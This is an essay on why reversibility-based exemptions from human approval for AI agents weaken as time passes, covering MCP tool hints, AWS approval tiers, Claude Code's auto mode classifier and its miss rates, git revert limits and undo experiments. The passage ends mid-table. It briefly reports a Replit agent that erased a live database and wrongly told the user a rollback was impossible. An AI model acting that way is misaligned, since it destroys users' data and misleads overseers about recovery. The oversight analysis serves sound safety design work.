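# How reversible actions by AI agents become irreversible over time

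## Why reversible actions are exempt from approval, and what time does to them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model, such as files, databases, calendars and payment accounts. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which of its actions a person should approve beforehand. A common rule lets the agent act alone when someone could undo the action afterwards, and requires approval when nobody could.

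Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on when they try, but the rule treats reversibility as a fixed property of the action. A file that an agent created a minute ago is easy to delete. A month later, deleting it may break another program that reads it every night, or destroy notes that a colleague has added to it. This matters for approval rules because people often discover mistakes well after they happen.

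### Tool calls and approval gates

A language model produces text, which affects the world only when a surrounding program reads it and runs something. A tool call is a structured request to run something, with a tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, defines a format for these requests. In the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model picks a tool named "get_weather", the application around the model sends that name and the argument "New York" to the server that hosts the tool, and the server returns the temperature. A call that runs a database command or deletes a file has the same form.

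An approval gate makes the agent wait for a decision, usually a person's, before a call runs. The Cloud Security Alliance places it "between intention and action," with each proposed action held in a queue until a person approves, rejects or modifies it. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the design of the approval prompts to whoever builds the application.

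Requiring approval for every call works badly. An agent may make hundreds of calls an hour, and it has to stop and wait each time. People also review less carefully as requests accumulate, so someone who has approved two hundred file reads will probably approve the next request too, even if it erases a table. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of a set of design guidelines from Amazon's cloud division called the Agentic AI Lens, similarly warns that uniform oversight either makes routine work very slow or lets a serious decision through unchecked. According to a March 2026 post on tool labels from Model Context Protocol (2026), some developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which means running the agent in an environment sealed off from anything valuable.

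Exempting a whole class of actions from approval is appealing because reviewers then see only the requests that deserve their attention. Reversibility is a natural basis for an exemption, since if an exempt action turns out to be wrong, someone can fix it with a little work.

### Labels that stay fixed

To apply an exemption, software must identify which actions qualify, usually from labels assigned in advance to each tool or type of action.

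AWS recommends sorting agent actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent performs them on its own. Notify actions carry medium risk and go ahead with the operator's knowledge. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for explicit human approval. AWS advises operators to write the tiers as formal policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can execute anything. The gateway therefore applies the policies while the agent runs, but the operator sorts the actions beforehand.

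The Model Context Protocol (MCP) takes a looser approach. A tool's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to it, and the application decides what to do with them. The definitions below follow *Class ToolAnnotations*, an MCP reference page for programmers.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
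| Destructive | The tool can make destructive updates, beyond merely adding things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as web search does | True |

By default, a tool without hints is assumed to make changes, possibly destructive ones, to be unsafe to repeat, and to interact with outside systems. If an application trusts the server, it might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. The trust is necessary because a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes things as read-only.

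None of the four hints indicates whether an action's effect can be undone. The closest is the destructive hint, which distinguishes destroying something from adding something. Sending an email only adds something, but nobody can take the email back once the recipient has read it. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a file, can quickly restore contents that were destroyed by overwriting.

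A scheme that does sort actions by undoing comes from Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*. Their concern is a user who changes their mind while the agent is halfway through a task, and they ask what the agent can still take back. They use four classes:

- Idempotent actions leave the outside world as it was, like reading a file or querying a database.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a file is the inverse of creating it.
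- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable. The agent sends a correction after a mistaken email, or cancels a ticket and pays the fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

("Idempotent" has a different meaning here than in MCP. Setting a bank balance to 100 is idempotent in MCP's sense, because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but it certainly changes the balance.)

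The compensable class has a long history in database engineering. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to run a long job without locking the whole database until it finishes. The system splits the job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step. If step four fails, the system runs the compensations for steps three, two and then one. This makes up for the effects without erasing every trace of them, and other programs can read and use the result of step one before its compensation runs. Recent agent systems borrow the idea. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which generates compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure.

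Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that fall into the idempotent or reversible classes. An agent with one tool from each of the four classes has a ratio of one half. They describe the ratio as "known before execution begins", which clearly expresses the fixed view that the tools' labels are enough to tell you how much of the agent's work you can take back.

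They tested a method built on these labels in 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3. When the user changed the request midway, the method looked for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new request. It kept the work before that action and reversed or compensated for what it could from that action onward, including later steps that did not conflict. The results were as good as those from starting over, with 14.6 times fewer completed steps wasted. However, the tools were simulations supplied with class labels that stayed correct by construction, so the test is evidence about how to use a correct label but doesn't measure how long a label stays correct.

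### The objection from time

The case against exempting actions on the strength of a fixed label runs as follows.

1. An exemption lets an action skip the approval gate because someone will be able to undo the action if it proves mistaken.
2. People undo a mistaken action only after they notice the mistake. So the undo has to work at the end of the detection delay, the time between the action and that moment.
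3. During the detection delay, later work may change the same state, other parties may act on the effect, and the means of recovery may lapse.
4. A label fixed in advance describes the situation directly after the action, and it stays the same whichever of these things happens.
5. Therefore a fixed label can exempt an action that nobody will be able to undo by the time anybody wants to.

This conclusion doesn't establish how often an action becomes irreversible before anyone notices the mistake, and for a great many actions that may well hardly ever happen. If an agent breaks a program and the tests fail thirty seconds later, nothing has had time to build on the mistake. The risk depends on how the detection delay compares with the undo window, the period during which someone can still undo the action with acceptable effort and disruption, and a fixed label includes neither quantity.

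A defender of fixed labels might answer that the gate would not have helped anyway. The person at the gate sees the request before anything has gone wrong, and if the mistake is subtle enough to stay hidden for a month, that person would likely have approved it. This is a fair point, and it limits what the objection can show: approval is valuable only for mistakes that a reviewer could have recognised in advance. But the exemption also has a cost of its own here. Nobody looked at the exempt action when it ran, so nobody is especially likely to remember it, suspect it or check on it, and the detection delay probably grows. (A notification, as in AWS's middle tier, is a cheap way to win some of that back.)

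Another possible answer is to treat an action as irreversible if it could ever become impossible to undo. But nearly every action that changes anything would then need approval, and the reviewers would be back to clicking "yes" two hundred times.

It is odd that exemptions have no expiry date when careful designers give approvals one. In UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents, an approval covers one exact action and lapses after 15 minutes, or sooner if the state that the reviewer looked at has changed. The program must check for such changes immediately before it acts. The slides treat a human decision as valid only for the circumstances in which the human made it. An exemption also rests on a judgment about circumstances, but it typically stays in force until somebody edits the policy.

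### Three ways to lose an undo

The events in premise 3 work differently, and they call for different remedies.

Later work on the same state can make an action harder to undo. Creating a file is the standard example of a reversible action, but a colleague might open the new file and spend an afternoon writing in it. The command to delete the file would still run without an error, but it would also delete the colleague's work. An exact undo, which removes an action's effect and leaves everything else as it is, is no longer possible, so the operator has to separate the agent's contribution from the colleague's by hand.

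Other parties can act on the effect of an action. Suppose an agent lowers a price in an online shop by mistake, and a customer places an order. Changing the price back takes a moment and disturbs nobody else's edits, but the order stands, and perhaps the customer has cancelled another purchase because of it. Anything that relies on an action's effect is a dependent of the action, whether it is an order, a report, a program or a decision. The operator's own dependents are a nuisance, but those held by outsiders are worse, because the operator may not know about them and cannot change them without the outsiders' cooperation. The UT Austin slides partly account for this. An edit in the agent's own working copy is automatic, while a draft that colleagues can see triggers a notification, although both count as reversible.

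Finally, an action can become irreversible because the means of undoing it are lost, even if its effect hasn't changed. A backup service may delete old backups on schedule, or the only employee with permission to restore a database may change jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes a small example. A server may give an agent a handle, a short identifier that the agent must present to work on something it created earlier, such as a shopping basket. The handle may expire after 24 hours of inactivity, and any call that uses it will then fail. The specification recommends stating the expiry rule in the tool's description, where the model can see it before it creates anything. A call may also fail if the agent has lost its access rights, since the specification advises servers to check authorization again on every call.

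Zhai and colleagues give two examples of irreversible actions, and both seem to depend on time. One is the deletion of unique data "without backup". The same deletion with a backup is recoverable, but it becomes irreversible on the day the backup expires, even if no one touches the data. The other is a *settled* transaction, and a payment may take some time to settle.

People and agents can also be wrong about whether an action can still be undone. The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives. The agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

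### When an undo survives later actions

A little algebra shows exactly when later work on the same state gets in the way. Write *s* for the state before the agent acts, *a*(*s*) for the state after action *a*, and *a*⁻¹ for the step that undoes *a*. The usual definition of a reversible action, which Zhai and colleagues use too, requires that *a*⁻¹, run directly after *a*, restores the prior state:

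*a*⁻¹(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

Now suppose that another action, *b*, runs before anyone notices that *a* was a mistake. The state is then *b*(*a*(*s*)). The operator wants to remove *a* and keep *b*, so the right result is *b*(*s*), the state that *b* would have produced alone. Running the undo gives *a*⁻¹(*b*(*a*(*s*))), and this equals *b*(*s*) exactly when *a* and *b* give the same result in either order:

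1. If *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*b*(*s*)), then *a*⁻¹(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *a*⁻¹(*a*(*b*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*).
2. If *a*⁻¹(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*), then applying *a* to both sides gives *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*b*(*s*)).

(Line 2 also needs *a* to cancel *a*⁻¹. That holds for an action such as "add 10" and fails for one that overwrites the old value, a complication that comes up in a moment.)

For example, an agent wrongly adds 10 to a bank balance of 50, and a customer then deposits 5, bringing it to 65. Subtracting 10 leaves 55, the balance the deposit alone would have produced. Additions give the same result in any order, so this undo keeps working however many deposits follow.

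Suppose instead that the agent sets the balance to 100. The old balance of 50 can't be worked out from the new one, so the system has to save it, and the undo is "set to 50". This undo works perfectly right after the agent's action. But if the customer then deposits 5, bringing the balance to 105, the undo sets it to 50 and erases the deposit. The order of the operations matters, because setting the balance to 100 and then adding 5 gives 105, while adding 5 first and then setting the balance gives 100.

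Undoing the change by subtracting 50 would give the correct 55. This illustrates the complication in line 2. When an action overwrites information, there may be several possible undos that all work perfectly right afterwards. The one to choose is one that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the later work. "Subtract 50" does this when the later work is a deposit, but "set to 50" does not. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a whole state at one moment, works like "set to 50" because it returns everything to how it was and so discards everything anyone has done since.

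Two actions can interfere even if each has an exact inverse. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 10 to a balance of 50, and the bank then pays 10 percent interest, which turns 60 into 66. Subtracting 10 leaves 56, but the account should hold 55, because the mistaken 10 earned 1 in interest. The operator could instead reverse both actions, newest first, dividing by 1.1 to get 60 and then subtracting 10 to get 50. Sagas use this order, and it always works if each step has an exact inverse. But it also removes the interest payment, which someone then has to run again. Reversing the oldest action first gives 56 and then about 50.91, instead of 50. The algorithm that Zhai and colleagues print goes oldest first, so it restores the exact state only when the actions it reverses give the same result in any order.

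The same analysis covers dependents if *s* includes the other parties' affairs. Suppose an account holds 20 and the agent wrongly adds 50. A standing order then pays the rent of 60, as it does whenever the balance covers it, leaving 10. Subtracting 50 now would leave the account overdrawn by 40, but without the mistake the rent would not have been paid and the balance would still be 20. The operator can't restore that state by changing the bank's own records, because the landlord has to return the rent. A lapsed backup is a different kind of failure, in which the operator can no longer run *a*⁻¹, even if running it would still undo the action.

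### Reversibility in planning theory

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Researchers in this field study reversibility because an irreversible action can lead the planner into a dead end, and their definitions have long made reversibility depend on the state. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework, and *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) develops two special cases of it.

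In their definition, an action is reversible relative to a set of states if, whenever it runs in one of those states, some sequence of further actions can restore that state. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence works for every state in the set where the action can run. It is *universally* reversible if the set includes every state in which the action can run. Labeling a tool reversible without conditions, and naming one undo step for it, amounts to claiming that it is both uniformly and universally reversible.

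A truck example shows how easily that claim fails. The truck drives from A to B along a one-way road. If roads also lead from B to C and from C to A, the driver can always return by that route, so driving from A to B is universally and uniformly reversible. Chrpa and colleagues then add a rule that a truck may enter a place only if it is free. The drive from A to B is unchanged, but the way back now depends on whether another truck is standing at C. The action is still reversible in states where C is free, but it is no longer universally reversible. More generally, they prove that, under mild conditions, an action is universally and uniformly reversible only if some way back involves no variables beyond those in the action's own precondition, the facts that must hold before it can run. An undo that relies on anything else, such as a free parking place, works only when that condition holds.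 By extension, an agent's undo that relies on a backup works only until the backup expires.

The planning definition still assumes that the return sequence runs directly after the action and that only the planner changes the world. If an agent's mistake is discovered a week later, the test would have to start from the state the world is in by then, and the target would be the state it would have been in without the mistake. Later refinements address other problems. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) covers actions with uncertain outcomes. It distinguishes between actions where a return to the prior state is possible after every outcome and actions where the return can end only in that state. Both notions are still relative to a set of starting states.

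Even in the simple setting, deciding whether an action is reversible is in general as hard as planning itself. It gets harder for families of actions, such as "delete file *x*" for any *x*, which are the closest thing in planning to a tool with arguments. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that extending the definitions to such families is less straightforward than it looks, and that some of the resulting questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. A label on a tool covers every possible argument, so whoever writes the label is answering a question of this kind by judgment.

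Some designers of agents have begun to check the current state before treating an action as reversible. POLAR, built by Kang and colleagues, combines hand-written labels with a check of the current database, and counts some tools as reversible only while a specified condition holds. It then scores the whole proposed sequence of calls by its weakest step and blocks anything below 0.80. In simulated customer-service tasks, this helped four of six models on airline bookings, but it raised the average task score in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. The strongest model on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Because POLAR checks just before the call, it can catch an action that already can't be undone, but not one that becomes irreversible the following week.

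The charter of the Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group includes the open question of whether the protocol should go beyond fixed labels and add annotations "that change between invocations". Such an annotation could reflect the state of a backup or a deadline at the time of the call, but it would have to be checked again later to help someone who discovers a mistake a month afterwards.

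## Edits by coding agents and the limits of reverting code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. In its usual mode, it can change most files in the project before any person or second model has looked at the change. The justification is that programmers keep these files under version control, usually with Git, so they can normally restore an earlier version with one command, at least at first.

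### What auto mode lets through

Claude Code originally asked its user before most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and tended to stop reading them closely. Some switched the prompts off altogether. Auto mode is an alternative to both habits, and Anthropic launched it on 24 March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It sorts actions into three tiers:

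1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed in advance, unless the permission is so broad that it would let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Writes and edits to files inside the project directory also run at once, because they are "reviewable via version control".
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

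The classifier makes a quick first pass that leans toward blocking, then a slower second pass that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Together, the two passes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

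Edits in the second tier never reach the classifier, so neither figure measures how often those edits are wrong. "Reviewable" is weaker than "reversible", because it means only that somebody can compare the new version with the old one later, and a programmer with many unreviewed changes may take a while to do so. Anthropic's introduction to Claude Code makes the stronger claim that "File edits are reversible", although it adds that the agent's snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

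A coding agent sometimes has to decide for itself which actions are reversible. *Proceed Without Asking*, by Claude Code user Elliot Milco, quotes an instruction from inside the program that tells the agent to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the user's request, and to stop only for destructive actions or a real change of scope. The instruction seems to apply only in some configurations.

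Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Still, users also approve 97% of real prompts, and the experiment counts against requiring a person to approve every file edit again.

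The second tier remains in place after these changes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits in the working directory still skip the classifier, except for writes to a list of protected paths. The rules for pushing, which means sending recorded changes to a shared copy of the project, have loosened. At launch, the default rules blocked pushes straight to the main branch, the version of the code that everyone on a project works from. They now allow pushes to any branch of the repository where the agent is working, including the main one, though a branch with a name like "production" gets separate scrutiny. The classifier still blocks the agent from overwriting shared history, merging a proposal that no human has approved, and releasing software to production.

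One of the newer checks does consider the project's current state. Before a command that would throw away unrecorded work, Claude Code runs "git status", which lists such work, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can then judge the same command harmless in one directory and destructive in another. Edits have no equivalent check, and one would, like POLAR's, run too early to catch later changes.

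### The share of actions that look irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API traffic and had Claude classify each one based on the call and its context, such as the instructions and earlier conversation. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

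This is a small share, but it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The share also depends on what agents mostly do now. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and because the researchers sampled single calls, a job with a hundred small file edits counts a hundred times as much as a job with one. Some of the calls probably came from tests or simulations, which the researchers could not reliably tell apart from real use.

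The researchers had no reliable way to link one request to the next, so they judged each call in isolation. This is an important limitation for studying how reversibility changes over time. The record of a call can show that an agent created a file on Monday, but not that a colleague's program was reading the file by Thursday. Linking the requests would only partly help, because the colleague's program is not part of the agent's session.

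The 0.8% therefore counts only calls that look irreversible when they run. Nobody has measured how many of the others become irreversible later, but if only 1% did, the share would rise from 0.8% to about 1.8%. As with the original 0.8%, most of these calls would be correct ones that nobody wants to undo.

### From a saved file to the main branch

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as a single line of text, and a programmer asks an agent to tidy up that part of the code. The agent writes a function, "split_address", that breaks an address into street, town and postcode, and changes the program to store these three parts instead of the original line. The function mistakenly drops flat numbers, but the shop's tests pass because none of the test addresses includes one.

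At first the edit exists only as saved files on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code takes snapshots of the files it edits, and its rewind command restores the old contents. By default, it keeps snapshots for only the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot. The snapshots don't cover file changes the agent makes through shell commands, or most edits by the helper agents it starts.

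Git can also restore the files, but only to a version that somebody recorded. If the programmer had spent the morning working on the same file without recording anything, restoring it from Git would remove that work along with the agent's mistake. The protection that version control offers for an exempt edit therefore depends partly on whether the programmer had recorded their own work before the agent started.

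Next, the programmer or the agent commits the edit, which means recording it in the project's history with a short description. While the commit exists only on this one computer, undoing it is about as easy as it will ever be, because the programmer can remove it from the history or replace it without having to tell colleagues.

A push changes that, because other people and automated systems can now copy the commit. Removing it from the shared history would require a force push, which overwrites the server's record. Copies on other computers would remain, and colleagues who had continued from the old history would have to repair their own copies. Programmers therefore usually leave the faulty commit in place and use "git revert" to add a second commit that reverses it. This repairs the current code but leaves the old contents in the history. If the agent had pushed a password by mistake,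 anyone with access to the history could still read it after a revert, so somebody would have to cancel the password.

Then a colleague merges the edit into the main branch. A revert now has to go through whatever review and testing the team requires, and new work starts from code that contains "split_address". If the edit arrived through a merge commit, which joins two lines of history, Git still treats the agent's branch as merged after a revert, which can surprise even experienced programmers. If somebody then repairs the flat numbers on that branch and merges it again, Git brings in the repair but not the original work. The team has to revert the revert to get that work back.

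### How git revert works, and what later commits do to it

To revert a commit, Git starts from the version of the project just after the commit and combines the changes made since with the changes that restore the version just before it. Git applies any change that appears in only one set, but if both sets change the same lines in different ways, it reports a conflict for a person to resolve.

For example, an agent might change "limit = 50" to "limit = 100" in a settings file. If later commits alter only distant parts of the file, the revert restores 50 and keeps all the later work. But if a colleague has since raised the limit to 105, Git stops without completing the revert. As in the bank balance problem, the undo could either set the limit to 50 or subtract 50 from it. Git does neither, which is reasonable because the file doesn't show whether the colleague wanted a limit of 105 or a limit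 five higher than before.

Some conflicts are trivial, such as the dozens a colleague can cause by reformatting a file without changing what the program does. Others are hard to resolve because someone has to understand both changes, and the people who wrote them may have forgotten the details or left the company. Researchers have used controlled Git experiments to test how well agents recover from such situations.

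A revert can also break something without causing a conflict that would alert anyone, because Git compares lines of text and does not check which parts of a program rely on others. Suppose that a colleague at the shop has since written a program, in a separate file, that prints parcel labels and calls "split_address". Reverting the agent's commit deletes that function without changing the label program, so Git finds no conflict and reports success. In many languages, the next build would fail within minutes. In Python, which looks up a function only when the program reaches the call, the error may not appear until somebody prints a label.

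The result could be worse if the label program never calls the function but reads the stored street, town and postcode. After the revert, new orders again store the address as a single line and leave those three fields empty, so the label program prints blank labels without any error. A test could catch this, but only if it covered both programs together.

The team could revert the label program too, starting with the newest commit, just as a saga undoes its latest step first. This is a modest job if the function has one or two dependents, but if forty commits by six people depend on it, and some of them also fix unrelated bugs, the team would have to undo weeks of good work to remove one function.

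How quickly does this get worse as a commit ages? There don't seem to be any published measurements of how conflicts or repair effort grow with a commit's age, which is surprising given how many public repositories somebody could run the experiment on. A toy calculation at least gives the shape. Suppose each later commit has a 0.5% chance, independently of the others, of touching the lines that the agent changed. The chance that a revert still applies without conflict after *n* later commits is then 0.995 to the power *n*:

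| Later commits | Chance of a revert without conflict |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 1,000 | under 1% |

A busy team might make 200 commits in a week, while a quiet one might take two years to make as many. Real commits are also not independent, since they cluster in a few busy files while other files go untouched for years. An edit to one of those untouched files may stay easy to revert for a long time. Calendar age is at best a proxy for the amount of later work on the same code. The calculation also leaves out reverts that apply cleanly but break something.

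### Releases and stored data

Once the shop releases the new code, reverting the commit in the repository is no longer enough, because the faulty version is already running. If it runs on the shop's own servers, the operator can put the previous version back into service (a rollback), which may take only minutes. If it runs on customers' phones, the customers have to install an update. If other companies have downloaded it as a published package, the registry's deletion rules also apply.

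Rollback also becomes harder as soon as the new version writes data in a new format. Say the shop has taken 3,000 orders since the release, each with its address in three parts. The previous version reads the address from a single line, which these orders don't have. The operator can restore a database backup from before the release, but that discards the 3,000 orders. The alternative is a program that converts the new records back to the old format, which somebody has to write and test while customers keep ordering.

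Neither route brings back the flat numbers or the parcels already sent without them. An old backup may still hold the full addresses of existing customers, but the shop never stored flat numbers for people who first ordered after the release, so somebody has to ask them.

Database software upgrades show the same pattern on a larger scale. MySQL, a widely used database program, does not support downgrading from version 8.0 to version 5.7. An operator who wants the older version has to restore a backup from before the upgrade, and loses whatever the database has recorded since.

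Teams can keep a rollback possible by changing a format in stages. They first release a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one. Once that version is running everywhere, they release a second one that writes the new format. If the second version is faulty, the team can go back to the first, which can read everything the second has written. The team can no longer go back to the original version, because it cannot read the new records. This approach requires an extra release, and the team has to maintain code for the old format for a while.

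An agent could make the change abruptly or in stages, and the second tier would exempt the edits in both cases. A defender of auto mode can reply that the edit is harmless until it reaches production, and that the classifier blocks production releases by default. I think this is the best argument for the tier, because the exemption applies while the edit is easy to undo and the classifier steps in at the point where undoing it becomes hard.

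That check has gaps, though. Whoever approves a release may be approving hundreds of edits at once, with nothing to show which one changes a stored format. Some teams also automatically release whatever reaches their main branch, so a push, which the current rules allow, can trigger a release. Branch protection on the server still applies to such a push, and users can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push.

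### Time limits on unreviewed reverts

Some software projects already treat reverting a recent change differently from reverting an old one. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires a second person to review almost every change. Chromium's *Code Reviews* exempts a few kinds of change that a program can verify as safe, including clean reverts. A bot named Rubber Stamper checks these and responds in about a minute.

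Google's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025) lists the conditions under which a revert can skip human review. The revert must only reverse the original change, must not touch any file the project has reserved for human review, and must fall within a time window, which is seven days unless the project sets a different one. Once the window has passed, the same revert needs a human reviewer.

Even a fresh revert needs approval from an owner, someone responsible for that part of the code, and the bot never gives that approval. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that without this rule, anyone who could create a revert could remove a security patch without involving anybody else. The same page sets a 14-day limit for using the bot to copy an already reviewed change to another branch.

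Chromium sets an even stricter limit on a commit's age when no person asks for the revert. Its testing infrastructure, LUCI, includes a service that searches for the commit behind a failure, called the culprit. According to LUCI's *revertculprit* (2025), the service's possible actions include creating a revert, submitting it, or only leaving a comment. Chromium's settings for broken builds cap the age of a revertible culprit at 21,600, which is six hours if the unit is seconds, and let the service submit at most four reverts a day.

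LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, has a similar but less precise norm. Its developer policy encourages quick reverts and allows them without prior discussion when a change is a couple of hours old, but not when it is two years old. The policy puts the cutoff at roughly a handful of days.

These limits apply to the undo, whereas Claude Code's exemption applies to the original edit, on the assumption that the undo will be available. Chromium's default suggests that one large project will accept a textually perfect revert without a human reviewer for only about a week after the original change. That figure is rough, because Google's guide doesn't derive it from data, and the worry about silently removed patches may have influenced it as much as later work did. But the default is a working example of a permission that expires with the age of the change.

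Even a prompt automatic revert can remove a change that broke nothing. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) studied automatic reverts at Google, where tests continue to run after a change is merged into the main code. When a test fails, a program searches for the change that broke it. The program identified the correct change for 99.54% of individual test failures, but only 77.37% of the changes it identified were actually at fault. The percentages differ because a change that breaks things tends to break many tests, and so accounts for many of the correct results. Reverting every change the program identified would have meant 20 to 130 wrong reverts a day, each of which sends a programmer looking for a bug that isn't there.

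Their method uses machine learning to pick out changes that almost certainly broke a test. It selected 55.7% of the changes that actually had, about twice as many as a simpler rule, while aiming for fewer than one wrong revert a day. "Safe" here means that the change really did break a test. Other changes may still depend on the reverted one, but this separate risk is presumably small when the revert comes soon after the change. The exemption for edits is therefore fairly well supported for mistakes that tests catch quickly. That support doesn't extend to the flat numbers, because no test checked for them.

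### Fixing forward

Instead of reverting an old mistake, a team can fix forward, which means writing a new change that corrects the mistake and leaves the later work in place. In the shop, somebody changes a few lines of "split_address" so that it keeps flat numbers. The label program continues to work, the data format stays the same, and nobody has to untangle forty commits. Fixing forward is usually the better choice for an old mistake with many dependents, and coding agents make it faster, since they can often write the correction and the missing test in minutes.

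Releasing a correction instead of reverting works when somebody understands the cause and the team can tolerate the fault until the correction is ready. During an outage neither may be true, so operators often roll back first and investigate afterwards. A feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off without a new release, can disable the faulty part while the team works on the correction. But the flag has to exist before anyone notices the mistake, and switching it off doesn't convert data that the new code has already written.

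Fixing forward also works only if the information needed for the repair exists somewhere. Correcting "split_address" protects future orders, but it can't fill in flat numbers that the shop never stored, and it doesn't help a customer whose parcel has already gone to the wrong door.

The objection therefore holds for many kinds of mistakes, but it changes the case for the exemption. A forward fix compensates for an edit without exactly undoing it, so the exemption would rest on the claim that somebody can repair the edit with reasonable effort. That effort depends on what others have built on the edit and which data it has touched, and we can't tell either from the fact that the original action was a file edit. The correction is also an edit inside the project, so it skips the classifier too. If the agent misunderstood addresses the first time and does so again, the first person who could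 notice is whoever reviews the merge.

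## An experiment on undoing agent actions after later work

An undo that works right after an agent's action can do damage once other people have changed the same file or records. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files, Git repositories and databases in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). In the central tests, a script made a change as an agent would, a second writer made a legitimate change nearby, and the script then tried to undo only the first change.

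### Five classes and a default gate

The tests examine a labeling scheme in which Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, based on what someone could restore or make up for afterwards, and suggest a rule for each class.

| Class | Name | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | An exact undo is available | Act, then notify |
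| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

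A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover malfunctioning tools. A call with several effects gets the class of the worst one. The class can also depend on the call's arguments, since a call that only previews a file edit changes nothing. Any unrecognised tool counts as R4.

To qualify as R1, a call has to meet three requirements:

1. A version history or a copy made before the call records the prior state in full.
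2. The principal, meaning the person or account on whose authority the agent acts, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might record every old value and still fail the second requirement, because the agent's account may lack permission to restore them. Deleting a public post fails the third requirement, because people may have read it before then.

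The software that implements the scheme includes an approval gate. By default, the gate prompts for approval of R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent's existing permissions. R1 is therefore the class that matters for an exemption based on reversibility, because its calls change something but can still skip the gate.

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 of them in R0, and of the 203 that change something, only 31 are in R1 and 115 are in R4. An operator can move more actions into R1 by arranging to save the prior state first. The operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the software must confirm the copy before the call runs.

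### Restoring a file that a colleague has since edited

For the file test, Waghmare and Sufi made four small text files. Two used only basic English characters and two used a wider character set, and the files in each pair had different line endings. The script tried to save a copy of each file and then make the agent's edit. The test covered four scenarios: no later edit, a later edit to a separate paragraph, a later edit to the same line, and a failure to save the copy.

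They tried three recovery methods in each scenario. The first wrote the saved copy back over the whole file, regardless of its current contents. The second did this only if the file was still exactly as the agent had left it. The third was a three-way merge, which is meant to remove the agent's edit and keep everything else. Testing the three methods on four files in four scenarios gave 48 observations. For each combination of method and scenario, the result was the same for all four files.

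| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
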